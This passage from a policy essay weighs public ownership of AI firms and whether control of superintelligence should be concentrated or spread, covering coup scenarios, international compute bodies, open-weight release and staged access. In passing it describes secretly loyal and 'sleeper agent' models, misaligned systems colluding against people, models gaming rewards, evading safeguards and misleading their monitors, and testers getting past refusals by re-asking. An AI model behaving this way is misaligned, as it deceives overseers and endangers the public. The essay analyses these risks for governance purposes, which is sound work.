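But a company can renegotiate a promise when it becomes expensive. OpenAI originally capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. It abolished the cap in its 2025 restructuring and gave the non-profit ordinary shares instead. The shares may be worth more or less than the old promise, but the change shows why a windfall clause would need an outside body with the power to enforce it.

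### Whether public ownership would concentrate power

In *Bernie's AI Fix*, Francis quotes David Sacks, the former White House adviser, who warned that nationalising AI would "accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward". The objection is serious because, under the Sanders bill, seven people would vote half the shares in every leading AI company, and the government that appointed them would also regulate those companies and buy their products.

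Bearer-Friend and Polcz say the commission's design, modelled on the Federal Reserve, would shield it from political pressure. The president could dismiss members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection may not hold, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several agencies with similar safeguards while their lawsuits continued. The leaders of the House and Senate majorities would also supply all the lists of candidates, so a party that held both chambers and the presidency could choose all seven members, including the three or more from outside the party.

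The bill places useful limits on the commission, which would have to publish its votes every quarter and could not use its shares to coordinate competing companies. But this ban might also prevent the commission from making all the laboratories slow down together, which could be the most valuable thing a public shareholder did in an emergency.

Ownership would also give the state a reason to protect the companies, as Prospect points out. If a safety rule cut their value by a tenth, the yearly payment would fall by about $100 per person. Voters would notice the loss, and the companies would publicize it. A tax on AI revenue creates the same temptation, but a shareholder gains or loses whenever expected profits change, so the pressure would begin as soon as someone proposed the rule.

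A handful of founders and large investors already control the leading laboratories. Taking half their votes would weaken them, but whether that spreads power depends on who gets the votes. The state doesn't need votes to share the profits. CEPR proposes that companies hand over non-voting shares in place of corporate tax. Norway's sovereign wealth fund may own at most 10% of the votes in any listed company and invests only abroad, which keeps it from running Norwegian businesses.

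Bearer-Friend and Polcz would object that non-voting shares leave the public with no say in decisions that affect everyone. A government could instead let citizens vote the fund's shares directly or choose one of several independent trustees to vote for them. Most people would probably not vote, as most small shareholders don't now, so the trustees would matter more than citizens' direct votes. It would be much harder for a president to gain control of the industry through a dozen trustees competing for citizens' support than by appointing the seven members of a single commission.

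## Deciding whether control of superintelligence should be spread out

Trustees who vote citizens' shares could influence an AI company, but the people who give a superintelligence its orders would probably have far more power than the company's shareholders. The hardest of the three decisions is whether those people should be few or many, partly because "decentralisation" can mean very different things.

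### Six things a government could spread

A government could spread any one of the things in this table while another stays in a few hands.

| What is spread | Example | What can stay concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Ten companies each train frontier models | The supply of chips, which nearly all come from TSMC |
| The model itself | A developer publishes its parameters | The chips needed to run many copies |
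| Permission to use it | A billion people use a chatbot | The power to change its instructions or switch it off |
| Chips | Every country gets a guaranteed share | The only superintelligent model |
| Profits | Every citizen gets a dividend | Votes on what the company does |
| Power to give orders or stop it | Several institutions must approve major actions | Development, in a single project |

If a developer published a superintelligence and each copy needed 25 H100s, a university with 100 chips could run four copies, while the five largest chip owners could run about 570,000 with the chips they held at the end of 2025. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2026 map of research on the subject, similarly notes that today's open-weight models still depend on hardware from a few companies.

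People can also use an AI system without controlling it. The public could use Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but a letter from a government department led the company to switch it off for everybody. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants everyone to share superintelligence and calls extreme concentration for the sake of safety "dangerous", according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Concentrating AI Power in a Few Companies Is 'Dangerous'*. Publishing models would serve that aim, but Meta would still have its data centres.

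In the strict sense, decentralisation means that many holders control advanced AI and none can override the rest. A chatbot with a billion users is not decentralised in this sense if its developer can switch it off. Most of the serious disagreement is about this strict sense. Today, no country earns more than about a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' article *Extreme power concentration*. A single controller of superintelligence could have a far larger share of the world's power than that.

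Both sides usually assume that researchers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their operators want. If they haven't, there may be nobody in control of a superintelligence, no matter how many people are supposed to be. More developers would also mean more chances for someone to build a superintelligence that nobody can control.

### The case for few controllers

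*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (August 2026), by the alignment researcher Seth Herd, makes the most direct case for having few controllers of artificial superintelligence (ASI). Herd would rather nobody built ASI until people understood it better, and would be undecided between few and many controllers if misaligned AI were not a danger. Herd's argument has four premises.

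#### Superintelligence would make mass killing cheap

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, largely because the bombs require rare materials, large factories and a lot of money. A superintelligence might design weapons that require none of these. One feared example is mirror life, synthetic bacteria built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. Herd compares AI to "a gun that can turn into a nuke", because an AI's owner could use it to invent new weapons or build a stronger AI.

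Critics answer that small groups have not clearly become more able to kill on this scale over time. The Mongols killed a large share of the world's population with bows and horses, and only states have nuclear weapons even now. They add that someone still has to turn a design into a weapon, and governments can restrict the materials, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Supporters of restriction reply that watching every laboratory could take more policing than controlling the AI.

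The premise is most convincing for biological weapons, because the materials are cheap and pathogens reproduce. It is much more speculative for the basement nuclear bombs and tiny assassin drones that also appear in these arguments.

#### Attack would beat defence

A defender has to stop every kind of attack, because an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose a superintelligence could design 20 kinds of weapon, and there is a 95% chance that a good defence exists against each. If those chances are independent, there is only a 36% chance that good defences exist against all 20.

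Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is the best-known advocate of building up defences. In July 2025 he replied to AI 2027, a scenario in which a misaligned superintelligence kills nearly everyone with a bioweapon. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) quotes his view that defence should "armor the sheep" more and hunt down the wolves less. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters. He also wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them, and he rejects the assumption that one dominant, aligned AI is the only safe path.

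Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, agrees with Buterin about that assumption, and agrees that armour is better where it works. But he argues that societies use police to prevent murder because they can't give everyone body armour. AI loyal to individuals also requires someone to solve alignment in time, and nobody does in AI 2027's worse ending. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying to Kokotajlo's post, doubts that defences will be built before they are needed, even when they are possible. He asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

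Buterin has also argued that strong defences in one field can make up for weak ones in another. Cannons made castles obsolete, but it isn't clear that war as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. The argument works for conquest, where an invader has to win in several ways at once, but not for a plague, because secure computers don't protect people from infection.

The 36% figure is probably too pessimistic, because one air filter stops many pathogens, so the 20 chances are not independent. Nobody knows whether defence can beat attack in every area, but good defences raise the level of AI that people can safely share, so they are worth building under either policy.

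#### Nobody can withdraw a published model

Supporters of restriction would keep the strongest models in a few hands at least until defences are in place, because nobody can recall the copies of a published model that turns out to be dangerous, and installing defences everywhere takes time.

This is a good reason not to publish a superintelligence early, but it doesn't show that one company or government should control it. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, favours broad access and open-weight models, but thinks that even competition between several closed laboratories is much less risky than having only one. Several closed laboratories could still merge into one or publish their models later, whereas a single controller might never let anyone revisit the choice.

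Restricting a model also gets harder as training becomes more efficient. Limiting it to a few actors therefore requires either increasingly wide surveillance or one early, drastic step to stop everyone else from building it.

#### Rivals would cut corners

Kokotajlo expects that making a superintelligence safe would set a company back by more than three months. A company two months ahead of its rivals could lose the lead by spending four months on safety, while one eight months ahead would still lead by four. Concentration therefore gives the leading developer time to work on safety, though a careless developer might not use it that way.

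Rivals might also attack one another. Herd's 2024 essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* compares many holders of self-improving AI to players in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would prefer peace, but each does better by striking first than by being struck, and there is no second round in which to punish the attacker. The most ruthless holder would then probably win.

In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, the economist Kaushik Basu draws the opposite lesson from nuclear history, pointing out that atomic bombs were used in war only while the United States had a monopoly on them. But that is a single case from the end of a world war, and the United States dropped no more bombs on cities in the remaining four years of its monopoly. Deterrence has since worked among a few states that can usually identify an attacker. It would be much less reliable among thousands of holders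 of superintelligence, some of whom could attack anonymously.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, is more optimistic about having several developers. In a reply to Kokotajlo, he argues that an AI takeover would depend on factories and equipment that take years to build, so a careful company six months behind could still help stop it. Lukas Finnveden, who has written with Davidson, warns that if every company's superintelligence were misaligned, the systems might cooperate against people and divide the gains. Naam wants different developers' AI systems to check each other. That would help most if the systems had different flaws, but companies that use similar data and training methods may build systems with similar flaws.

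### The case for many controllers

#### Seizing a state without soldiers

A coup normally needs other people's cooperation. Officers join only if they expect others to, soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can delay orders they think illegal. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation, even in an established democracy.

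They describe three ways it could happen. In the first, a leader could replace people with AI systems loyal only to that leader. In one scenario, an army buys robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority. The robots might then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers could have refused.

The loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive might have AI researchers build it into the next model, which would build it into the one after, until the army was using robots that served the executive. Researchers have already made "sleeper agent" models that hide their goals until they can act on them. Today's versions are crude, and building a secret loyalty into a leading model without colleagues noticing would be very difficult, but it would become much easier once AI systems did the colleagues' work.

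A few people could also attempt a coup by keeping the strongest model to themselves and using it to plan, hack and design weapons. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the largest AI company could have 10²³ operations a second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion human-level workers, working day and night. About 20 million people worldwide do research and development today. The plotters wouldn't need to defeat the entire army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the fight.

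Once in power, the plotters could replace even their own allies. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, has a similar worry about governments in general. In *These Parchment Barriers*, he cites the philosopher David Hume's remark that rulers have only opinion to support them, but this may stop being true when machines do the policing.

Davidson and colleagues assume AI that surpasses top human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and two of their three routes to a coup also require governments or armies to rely on it. They do not say how many leaders would attempt a coup, and they accept that a powerful leader might remove the safeguards first.

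The argument doesn't support giving everyone a superintelligence, because a disloyal colonel with a private copy would be a new danger. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing access among several independent institutions, buying military AI from more than one supplier, and preventing any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup. They think a serious risk would remain even with several equally capable AI companies. Checks on the people who give the orders therefore matter more than the number of companies.

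#### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues in *All Watched Over* (July 2026) that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, including governments, safety-minded laboratories and the AI itself. He writes that the United States has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances, not because all its presidents were saints or geniuses.

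Barak accepts that the risks are real, as were the threats from Soviet spies in the 1950s and terrorists after 2001. He thinks Americans gave up too much freedom in response to those threats and later recognized it. He wants safeguards based on evidence about each danger, and expects the pursuit of perfect safety to fail and to reduce people's freedom. His examples are less reassuring if one mistake could kill most people, because few people would be left to learn from it.

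The record of unaccountable rule is a stronger argument for spreading out control. India had repeated famines that killed millions under British rule, and has had none on that scale since independence. Railways, relief programmes and better crops helped, but so did voters' power to remove a government that let them starve. A ruler who controlled superintelligence would not need votes to stay in power.

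Spreading power doesn't guarantee that anyone corrects mistakes. If ten institutions must all agree before a superintelligence acts, any one of them can also block it from correcting an earlier mistake. And some mistakes, such as releasing a pathogen, can't be corrected no matter how many controllers there are.

#### Power that never comes back

Dictators grow old, lose allies and die, but Davidson and colleagues think coup leaders with advanced AI could stay in power indefinitely, because AI systems could keep pursuing the leaders' goals far into the future. If the coup happened in the country with the most advanced AI, its leaders might also gain control of the rest of the world.

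Some people argue that a safety-minded group should take control and share it later. Barak doubts this would work and compares it to bloody revolutions that end in authoritarian rule. George Washington did give up power after two terms, but he governed through people who could have resisted him.

Shared control might not last either. If many holders fought and one won, the world would still end up with a single controller, probably a ruthless one because the fighting would favour ruthlessness. The danger of permanent rule is therefore a reason to prevent both a coup and a free-for-all.

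### A weapon that any holder could build

Suppose any superintelligence could design a weapon that would kill most people, and its holder could build it in a garage. Suppose also that each holder has a one-in-a-million chance each year of trying to use such a weapon.

| Holders | Expected attempts a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
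| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Nearly 100% |

If a billion people held the weapon, defences would have to stop all but one attempt in 100,000 to keep the yearly chance of a successful attack near 1%. Rulers may be more likely than average to use it, since ruthless people seek power. But even if a ruler were 1,000 times as likely as anyone else to do so, the yearly risk from a single ruler would be only 0.1%.

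In this case the argument against giving everyone unrestricted access seems decisive. Naam says he would change his mind about plural AI if he believed that a model by itself posed a material risk of extinction, so he and Herd disagree partly about how likely that danger is.

The table is a much weaker argument for having only one controller. Going from one holder to 100 adds about a hundredth of a percentage point a year to the risk, which may be worth accepting to make a permanent dictatorship less likely. Most people could still use the AI without having full control of it, through a service that refused to help build the weapon, much as they use commercial chatbots now.

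Someone would have to enforce the refusals and make sure nobody trained an unrestricted copy. Herd thinks this would take surveillance so thorough that whoever ran it would hold the ultimate power anyway, which would defeat the purpose of spreading AI. The danger is real, but several institutions could share the enforcement, and officials who inspect large chip clusters don't need to read everyone's messages. The problem becomes much worse if someone can design the weapon on a laptop.

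### One well-meaning ruler

Suppose one person controls the only superintelligence, wishes others well and has no rivals. Herd thinks this would probably turn out well. He argues that past rulers did most of their harm out of fear, greed or ignorance. Many monarchs faced death if they lost power. King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for its rubber. A Soviet party boss promised to triple meat production and had so many animals slaughtered that later output collapsed.

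A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have nobody to fear, could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing, and could get an honest answer to any question. Herd believes most people feel more goodwill than malice towards others, so he expects secure power to make an ordinary ruler kinder over decades or centuries. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, and the chance of a very bad one at 1–10%.

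One reader of *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* dismissed the evidence as "wishful thinking". The reader argued that good people are those who don't hurt others even when tempted, so rulers who tortured and raped for profit or pleasure have already shown that they aren't good. Herd replied that profit wouldn't tempt someone who could already produce anything, and that even powerful people usually have more empathy than sadism. He also repeated that a single ruler would not be safe.

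Herd's opponent in a written debate pointed out that Leopold treated Belgians well while terrorising the Congolese, over whom he had more power. A ruler who needed nobody's work might neglect people or push them aside, as the early United States did to Native Americans. A kind ruler with a strict ideology could also impose it on everyone for their own good.

The weakest part of Herd's case is the idea that the superintelligence would be an honest adviser to its ruler. Rulers have often preferred flatterers, and this ruler could order the superintelligence to flatter. Herd expects that few would deliberately choose to be deceived, but a ruler could also never ask the difficult questions. Another critic imagined a three-year-old who gets every wish and is never challenged except on request, and doubted that the child would ever grow up.

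Herd admits that his percentages are guesses, because nobody has ever held power this secure. They still imply that a group is safer than an individual. For example, a country might independently pick nine people, each with a 5% chance of being a terrible choice. If the nine share one superintelligence and a majority must approve every order it is given, the chance that terrible people control it, which takes at least five of them, is about 1 in 30,000. If each of the nine has a separate superintelligence and can act alone, there is a 37% chance that at least one of them is terrible.

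Herd agrees that a small, cooperative group would be safer than one person, and that having some democratic process direct the group would be much better. The calculation fails if the nine are friends from the same company or political faction, as they most likely would be after a coup, because they would probably all be good or all be bad.

### A model with 10,000 to a million power-holders

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that between 10,000 and a million people should hold power if the aim is the best possible long-term future. That is between one in 800,000 and one in 8,000 of the about 8 billion people alive.

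The main model imagines that power-holders bid for resources in space after AI has advanced very rapidly. Most of them are "easygoers", who want a pleasant life nearby and don't care about distant galaxies. A few are "bodhisattvas", who have the right values and want to fill the universe with flourishing beings. A few others are "rivals", who want the same resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space empty. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the future achieves this share of its possible value:

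*B* / (*B* + *R*).

If very few people hold power, there is probably no bodhisattva among them, so the distant resources produce little of value. Each additional person raises the chance of including one, but once the group is large enough to include both types, adding more people no longer changes the expected share.

Forethought then adds "destroyers", any one of whom would reduce the value to zero. The middle column below uses Forethought's example, in which 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and 1 in 10,000 is a rival. The last column adds destroyers at a rate of 1 in 100,000, which is within the range Forethought guesses.

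| Power-holders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1 million | 50% | 0.002% |

These rates are very uncertain. Forethought estimates that between 1 in 4 and 1 in a million people are bodhisattvas, so adding more people could keep helping up to about a million.

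Another part of the analysis gives a similar upper figure. Suppose each person values a dollar spent on a shared good, such as preventing suffering, a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on their own private project. A deal in which everyone contributes to the shared good is then worthwhile only if at least 1,000 people join. Forethought thinks people could value shared goods as little as a millionth as much as their own projects, in which case the deal would need a million participants.

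Power-holders might also improve one another's values, because equals can contradict each other in a way that a dictator's courtiers can't. A group of 10 to 100 equals is enough to get most of that benefit. Larger groups, up to about 10,000 people, are also more likely to include someone with a rare but important moral insight.

The author thinks the best number of power-holders is higher than these figures. The models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power, the illegitimacy of coups, and the tendency of power grabs to put bad people in charge. They also assume that doubling resources always doubles their moral value, and dropping that assumption would probably favour more power-holders. Finally, they assume that power-holders differ from one another as much as people picked at random from the whole world. The members of any real group that seized power would be much more alike, so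 the group would have less moral diversity than its size suggested.

The results depend too much on guesses to be used to set the size of any institution. But they suggest that spreading control from one ruler to a few thousand very different people matters far more than spreading it from a million to a billion. Forethought concludes that preventing coups by small groups is more important than preventing milder kinds of concentration, such as growing inequality of wealth.

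The lower figure, 10,000, depends heavily on destroyers, who matter only if one person can ruin the future alone. Forethought considers that somewhat unlikely, and a single voter can't do it. So an electorate of 200 million could share control of a superintelligence without giving 2,000 people the power to each destroy the world. But a bodhisattva needs their own resources to spend. Under this model, it is therefore better to spread wealth and votes widely while letting very few people, or none, command a superintelligence alone.

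## Arrangements for spreading or concentrating control

Governments could organise control of the strongest AI systems in five main ways. A country could run a single national project, license several companies, join an international body, let developers publish their models, or restrict each model at first and widen access in stages. Some of these combine easily. For instance, an international body could hire a private company to build a model and then release that model in stages.

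| Arrangement | Who can stop the system | Who could misuse it | How it is likely to fail | First sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | The head of government, and legislators if they know enough | Whoever runs the project or the country | Leaders ignore the checks once they have the strongest AI | Officials stop briefing legislators |
| Several licensed companies | Each company, and the government that licenses it | Executives, staff with access, and officials who favour one company | Companies cut safety work to keep up with rivals | Less time between training and release |
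| International body | Member states, by voting or using off-switches | The country that hosts the chips | The host seizes the chips, or members can't agree | The host keeps out other members' technicians |
| Open-weight release | Nobody, once people have copies | Anyone with enough chips | Someone removes the safeguards and attacks with the model | A downloadable model matches a restricted one at hacking |
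| Access that widens in stages | The developer, and any regulator that approves each stage | Insiders and early users | The stages stop widening | A release date passes with no published reason |

### One national project

Some people want the United States to merge its leading AI laboratories into one government-led project, like the Manhattan Project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) analyses how this would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

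A merger would end the race between American companies, but regulation might slow that race without one. Competition also has benefits, since companies look for faults in one another's models and publish safety research to appear responsible.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips could extend the American lead, which would leave more time to pause for safety work. The five largest American developers together used about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. If compute doubles every nine months, the gain equals about 16 months of growth, although the companies need many of those chips to serve customers. But China might pool its own chips in response, or blockade Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

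A single project would have fewer computer systems to defend and could use the government's best security, but it would attract more serious attacks. Forethought therefore expects a merger to do more to keep models away from terrorists than from Chinese spies.

Forethought concludes that it is "very unclear" whether a merger would be good or bad, but its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no competitor able to expose wrongdoing, little commercial reason to share its best models, and close ties to one president. Congress could write checks into law, but the people running the project might ignore them once they had the strongest AI.

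Forethought says this guess could be wrong if it is impossible to secure several projects against theft, if regulation fails to slow the race between companies, or if China lacks the chips to respond. It could also be wrong if the danger of an AI takeover outweighs the danger of dictatorship. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% would give much more weight to even small reductions in that risk.

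The researchers are more confident that a project's design matters more than the number of projects. For example, a law could limit a central project to pretraining and safety tests, and require it to share models nearly as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them.

One argument for a merger has weakened since 2024. The order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed that the US government can stop a private company's model within hours without owning the company.

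### Several licensed companies

The current American system is close to this arrangement, although no law yet requires the licences. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that a government can forcibly take over a company that is becoming too powerful, but nobody inside the country can do the same to a government project. The government's check on companies works only while the two stay independent of each other.

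Foreign customers have much less say. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) describes how the June order, which responded to a domestic worry about cybersecurity, also cut America's allies off from the leading model as a side effect.

Regulators could publish the time between the end of training and release for every frontier model, since this time should shrink if companies cut safety work to keep up with rivals. Forethought also suggests requiring companies to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

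One company could instead pull far ahead, particularly if its AI speeds up its own research. To limit the lead, Forethought proposes requiring the leader to sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better algorithms) of its best one. If training compute grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year, and the rule would keep rivals within about 14 months of the leader. That could still be a decisive lead if AI were designing its own successors. Raising the threshold from a tenth to half would cut the gap to about four months.

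### International bodies

Most proposals for an international body borrow from CERN, Intelsat or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

A "CERN for AI" would be a shared laboratory for building AI models, named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund and run together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of countries other than the United States and China, with CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, warns that such a laboratory would struggle to keep secrets if its staff came from all over the world. CERN never had this problem because its research isn't dangerous to share.

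Intelsat began building a global satellite network in the 1960s. Its member countries were shareholders, with votes roughly in proportion to their investment in the network and their use of it. The Soviet Union and its allies built a rival network called Intersputnik, so a similar organization for AI would not by itself prevent competing projects.

The IAEA inspects nuclear sites that others build and run. A similar agency for AI could test models and check the work of national regulators. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), AI has a more concentrated supply chain than nuclear technology. Each of the sensitive goods covered by nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. This concentration is an advantage for oversight only if AI progress keeps depending on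 large amounts of compute, which the paper assumes.

#### A joint project with an American majority

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes an Intelsat-style project. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Members would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough for most decisions. Releasing a model or changing its basic goals would require two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block either.

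Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to off-switches. The project would also encrypt its models and divide the parameters among the founders, six of whom would have to agree to decrypt them. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI. But encryption mainly protects a stored model. To run the model, the chips normally have to decrypt it, and half of those chips would be in the United States.

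The author tentatively prefers this project to an American project, regulated companies or a UN project, but worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. This preference seems to conflict with Forethought's 2024 guess that merging Western projects would do harm. The main difference is that in this project foreign governments could restrain the US government, so the case for it depends heavily on whether the off-switches would work.

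#### Widely held shares in AI companies

Bostrom's own proposal, "open global investment", needs no new international organisation. AGI companies would sell shares to people, funds and governments everywhere, including rivals such as China, perhaps with any one country's stake capped at 20%. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Foreign investors would share the profits, so they would have less reason to race against the companies or sabotage them. The companies and the government would each have enough power to resist the other, which Bostrom calls a kind of dual veto.

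Part of this is already happening. Anthropic's shares were trading publicly by November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

Bostrom calculates that the proposal would spread ownership slightly more equally than American nationalisation. On the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, world share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. Both are extremely unequal, and owning shares does not guarantee control. In Bostrom's illustration, founders' shares carry 1,000 votes each and ordinary shares carry one, so if founders' shares made up 1% of the total, founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says votes should ideally be spread widely too, but founders have little reason to agree to that.

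Bostrom also suggests giving foreign governments keys to the data centres, to discourage the host country from seizing the centres. Each government would regularly send a coded message, and the chips would stop if too few messages arrived. With nine governments and a minimum of four messages, any six governments could halt the chips by staying silent. Bostrom intends the whole arrangement for the years before full superintelligence and expects governance would have to change again afterwards.

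#### Shared data centres that members can shut down

A more drastic proposal from 2026 would move most of the world's frontier compute into a few closely monitored sites under an international organisation. The organisation could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safe and building defences, and members would gradually get back computing time for approved uses. About 30% of the members could together switch off the chips, even if the organisation objected. As a last resort, any member with the means could bomb a site, so the sites would be far from cities.

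A low threshold makes it easier to stop a dangerous project but also easier to stop a harmless one. Suppose there are ten members. Each has a 5% chance a year of demanding a shutdown for a bad reason, and a 70% chance of recognising a real emergency. If they decide independently, the chances are:

| Members needed for a shutdown | Needless shutdown in a given year | Shutdown in a real emergency |
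|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 1% | 99.8% |
| 7 | Almost 0% | 65% |

Requiring three of ten members does well on both criteria, which supports a threshold of about 30%. That support is weaker if members act in blocs, because three close allies might all make the same mistake.

Persuading the United States and China to hand over their chips would be much harder than choosing a threshold. Under the plan, European countries would put pressure on both, partly by announcing in advance under what conditions they would intervene. Threatening a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that the plan is meant to prevent. The off-switches are also unproven, and a host country could surround a site with troops and try to disable the switches.

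### Open-weight release

Open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. On a different index, Epoch AI finds that the lag has averaged four months since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

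Open models seem to be further behind at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave six to seven months in October. The gap may now be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models are nine months behind because of tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation (training one model on another's answers). None of these figures counts the closed companies' unreleased models.

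Restricting a closed model therefore seems to delay public access to a comparable one by only months. In June the US government withdrew Claude Fable 5 because of its hacking abilities. Since 1 December anyone has been able to download Ergo, which has about the same general score and which nobody can withdraw, though it may well be worse at hacking.

That permanence is also the main appeal of open models. Users can keep their data on their own machines, and no company or foreign government can change the model or cut them off. A Canadian hospital that lost access to Fable 5 in June could have kept using a downloaded model. Outside researchers can also examine open models, which helps some safety work. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that if American rules penalised open models, other countries would take the lead in them.

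The same permanence makes misuse hard to stop. Anyone with the parameters can remove many of the safeguards, and the developer can't watch for attacks or ban users. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again. A long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

American policy on open models is unsettled. The voluntary testing framework leaves them out, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), but Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told AI companies in August they might extend it. The White House also considered sanctions on Chinese developers and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, but backed off for now, according to The Decoder.

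Many people still expect restrictions. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported in July that support for a ban was growing again because Chinese models had improved, fears about hacking had increased and some opponents of regulation had left the government. A government that restricts closed models for their hacking abilities will find it hard to ignore an equally capable model that anyone can download. But a national ban would mainly stop law-abiding companies, since criminals could still get copies from abroad. Critics had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business, but the company denies ever advocating one and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

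The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving AI companies the exemption from competition law that they want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would have to publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent tests of the risks. The AI 2040 plan would have the methods published instead of the models.

### Access that widens in stages

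A developer can release a new model in stages, first to its own staff, then to outside testers, then to selected organisations and finally to the public. In September OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This gives defenders time to repair weak systems before attackers get the same tools.

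The delay also gives insiders an advantage. If a laboratory builds a much better model every three months and the public gets each one nine months later, insiders are always three generations ahead. Publishing the planned date of each stage would at least make it obvious when the delay was growing.

#### Models that never leave the company

Some models may never get past the first stage, internal use. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the story, which drew on more than two dozen sources. One worry was that reinforcement learning teaches models to game their rewards and get around safeguards. The other was that models increasingly hide their reasoning, and that some give misleading explanations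 to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop.

Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a middle option, in which customers could use the models only through particular business, scientific and mathematical applications. A drug company could then get help with a molecule without getting access to a general-purpose model that could also be used for hacking.

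Keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from misusing it, but the model could still escape its developer's control, and a few executives gain abilities that nobody else has. In its reply to Axios, Anthropic agreed that internal models can still be dangerous and said it might delay or withhold releases even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

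Companies already use models they don't plan to sell. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions. A licence required only for release would not cover such a model, even if it helped build the next one.

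### Checks that suit any arrangement

#### Access for the legislature

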